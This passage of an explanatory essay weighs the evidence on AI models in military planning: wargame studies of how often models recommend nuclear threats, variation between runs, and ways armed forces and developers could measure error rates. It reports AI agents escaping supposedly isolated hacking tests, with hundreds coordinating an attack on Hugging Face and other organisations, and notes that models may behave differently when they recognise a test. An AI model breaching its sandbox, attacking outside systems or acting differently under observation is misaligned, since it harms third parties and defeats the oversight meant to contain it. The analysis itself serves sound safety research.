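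The options a model is given also affect what it recommends. Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of their prompts with "None of the above" added, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed conditional cooperation. In the main experiment, where the models could only cooperate or refuse, two of the eight refused about 70 per cent of the time. In some of those cases, they may have recommended conditional cooperation if it had been an option.

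The models' answers varied when Jensen and colleagues repeated prompts with the same wording, shuffling the order of the options and using a setting that allows some randomness. All five answers to an escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model gave a nuclear recommendation in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because states have different nuclear doctrines. A quarter of the reviewed answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

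Nothing real is at stake in any of these experiments. Human players also know that nobody will die, but they have some idea of what a nuclear war would mean for them and their families. Payne suggested that models may lack the fear that restrained leaders in 1962. Whether a model would behave differently in a real crisis depends on whether its input differs from that of a test. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences, but gave the countries names such as Red and Purple, which may have suggested a game. Some models can recognise that they are being tested and may change their behaviour, which makes tests even less reliable as a guide to actual use.

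### From launch decisions to planning

Critics of these experiments can object that no government intends to let a language model decide on nuclear war, and Payne agrees that nobody proposes this. If the launch rates are forecasts of what a machine would do with the authority to launch, they apply to an arrangement that no military is proposing.

Payne and Jensen et al. both defend their work on the grounds that armed forces are adopting similar models for tasks that come before a decision. According to Scharre and Depp, the Pentagon's AI work now concentrates on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. Fujimoto and Benz point out that defence contractors have partnered with prominent AI companies, and they expect the most advanced commercial models to become part of existing military tools.

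This answer justifies studying the models but changes which results matter. Touchent's launch rates are weak evidence about a planning tool, because no planner would describe a crisis as a game that the adviser must win. The experiment by Jensen and colleagues is closer to staff work, in which planners prepare several courses of action for a leader to compare. Jensen's team warned that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem more normal.

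The variation between runs may be a more immediate problem. An officer who asks a model for a recommendation once and passes it on cannot know whether the model would have recommended a nuclear threat if asked again. Asking five times would often reveal the disagreement. Consistent advice can still be bad, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

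None of these experiments measured how real officials respond to a model's advice. An official might discard a reckless recommendation, or accept it because the model's earlier advice had been good. Jensen and colleagues listed research on how people and models work together as one of the next steps. They tested the models without the documents, tools and special instructions that a military version would have, any of which could change the answers.

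Tests of escalation can also miss errors that cause trouble in practice. In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot misidentified the cargo but did not recommend an attack. A model that chose the most cautious option in every simulated crisis could make the same mistake.

### Failures outside the simulator

In two accidents in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. The accidents establish that a military can keep people in charge of an automated weapon and still kill its own side's aircrew. They are firmer evidence of this than any wargame could be, because they don't depend on a simulation being realistic.

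The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft by Patriot batteries in 2003 don't establish an error rate, because that also requires the number of times the system could have made the same mistake. Two shootdowns in 20,000 friendly flights would be one per 10,000, while two in two million would be one per million (both flight totals are invented). Any such rate would apply only to that system in that war. Patriot's software followed programmed rules, so its error rate would be weak evidence of how often a learned model misidentifies aircraft. The crews' habit of relying on automatic settings is more likely to carry over to other systems, since it depends on how an armed force trains its crews and how much time they have.

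In the summer of 2026, AI developers disclosed another kind of accident, in which models being tested reached real computer systems outside the test. OpenAI reported in August that its AI agents (models that can carry out a series of actions on a computer by themselves) had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported the same month that the attack had begun during a test of the agents' hacking skills. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that went back to April. In both companies' tests, the isolation failed even though the developer had believed it was sound.

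These incidents show that agents can attack real systems that their developers never meant them to reach. Developers may also be slow to notice such attacks. OpenAI says it traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

The 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack were in contact with one another, so their behaviour is better treated as one event with a common cause than as 700 separate failures. The attack therefore does not show that 58 per cent of agents will attack outside systems. Calculating a rate per test would require knowing how many similar tests ended without a breach. A test of hacking skills also deliberately encourages agents to break into systems, whereas a task such as summarising intelligence reports would not.

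Two leading companies wrongly believed that their own tests were isolated, so a developer's belief that a system is isolated is weak evidence that it is. This matters for some safety arguments, which assume that a model has no connection to critical systems. The incidents involved no weapons and are not evidence that an AI agent could launch a missile.

### The missing record of military use

There is strong evidence that AI systems can recommend nuclear strikes, misidentify targets and reach systems they were supposed to leave alone. The rate at which models recommend nuclear strikes is known only for particular tests, and it changes with the wording, rules and options. There is almost no public evidence about how often any of these failures happens in military use.

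Armed forces could collect much of the missing data. For each version of a model, they would have to record how often people used it and for what task, whether officers accepted, corrected or rejected its output, and whether that output later proved right. They would need the total number of uses to calculate an error rate, even if they had a complete list of errors. They would also need to distinguish routine work from work during a crisis.

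A log of known errors would understate the true number because it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. Independent reviewers could correct for this by checking a random sample of reports. Suppose a hypothetical command produces 50,000 AI-assisted reports a year and its officers catch five serious errors. Reviewers then check 1,000 of the remaining reports and find two more. That suggests about 100 uncaught errors a year, twenty times as many as the officers caught. With only two errors in the sample, the true number could plausibly be from about 12 to 360, so the reviewers would need a larger sample for a precise estimate.

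An armed force could test planning tools by giving the same simulated crisis to many teams of officers and letting a randomly chosen half use a model. If the teams with the model proposed nuclear threats more often, that would be direct evidence that its advice influences plans. The evidence would still come from an exercise, but it would be based on officers' decisions instead of the answers of a model working alone.

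AI developers could publish how many tests of each kind they run, how many end with an agent reaching something outside the permitted area, and how long each breach goes unnoticed. Outsiders could then calculate the number of breaches per test and see whether it falls as developers improve their safeguards.

Evidence from crises would remain the largest gap, because crises are rare and their records are usually secret. The American military's files from the war with Iran may contain the best existing evidence of how analysts use these models under pressure.
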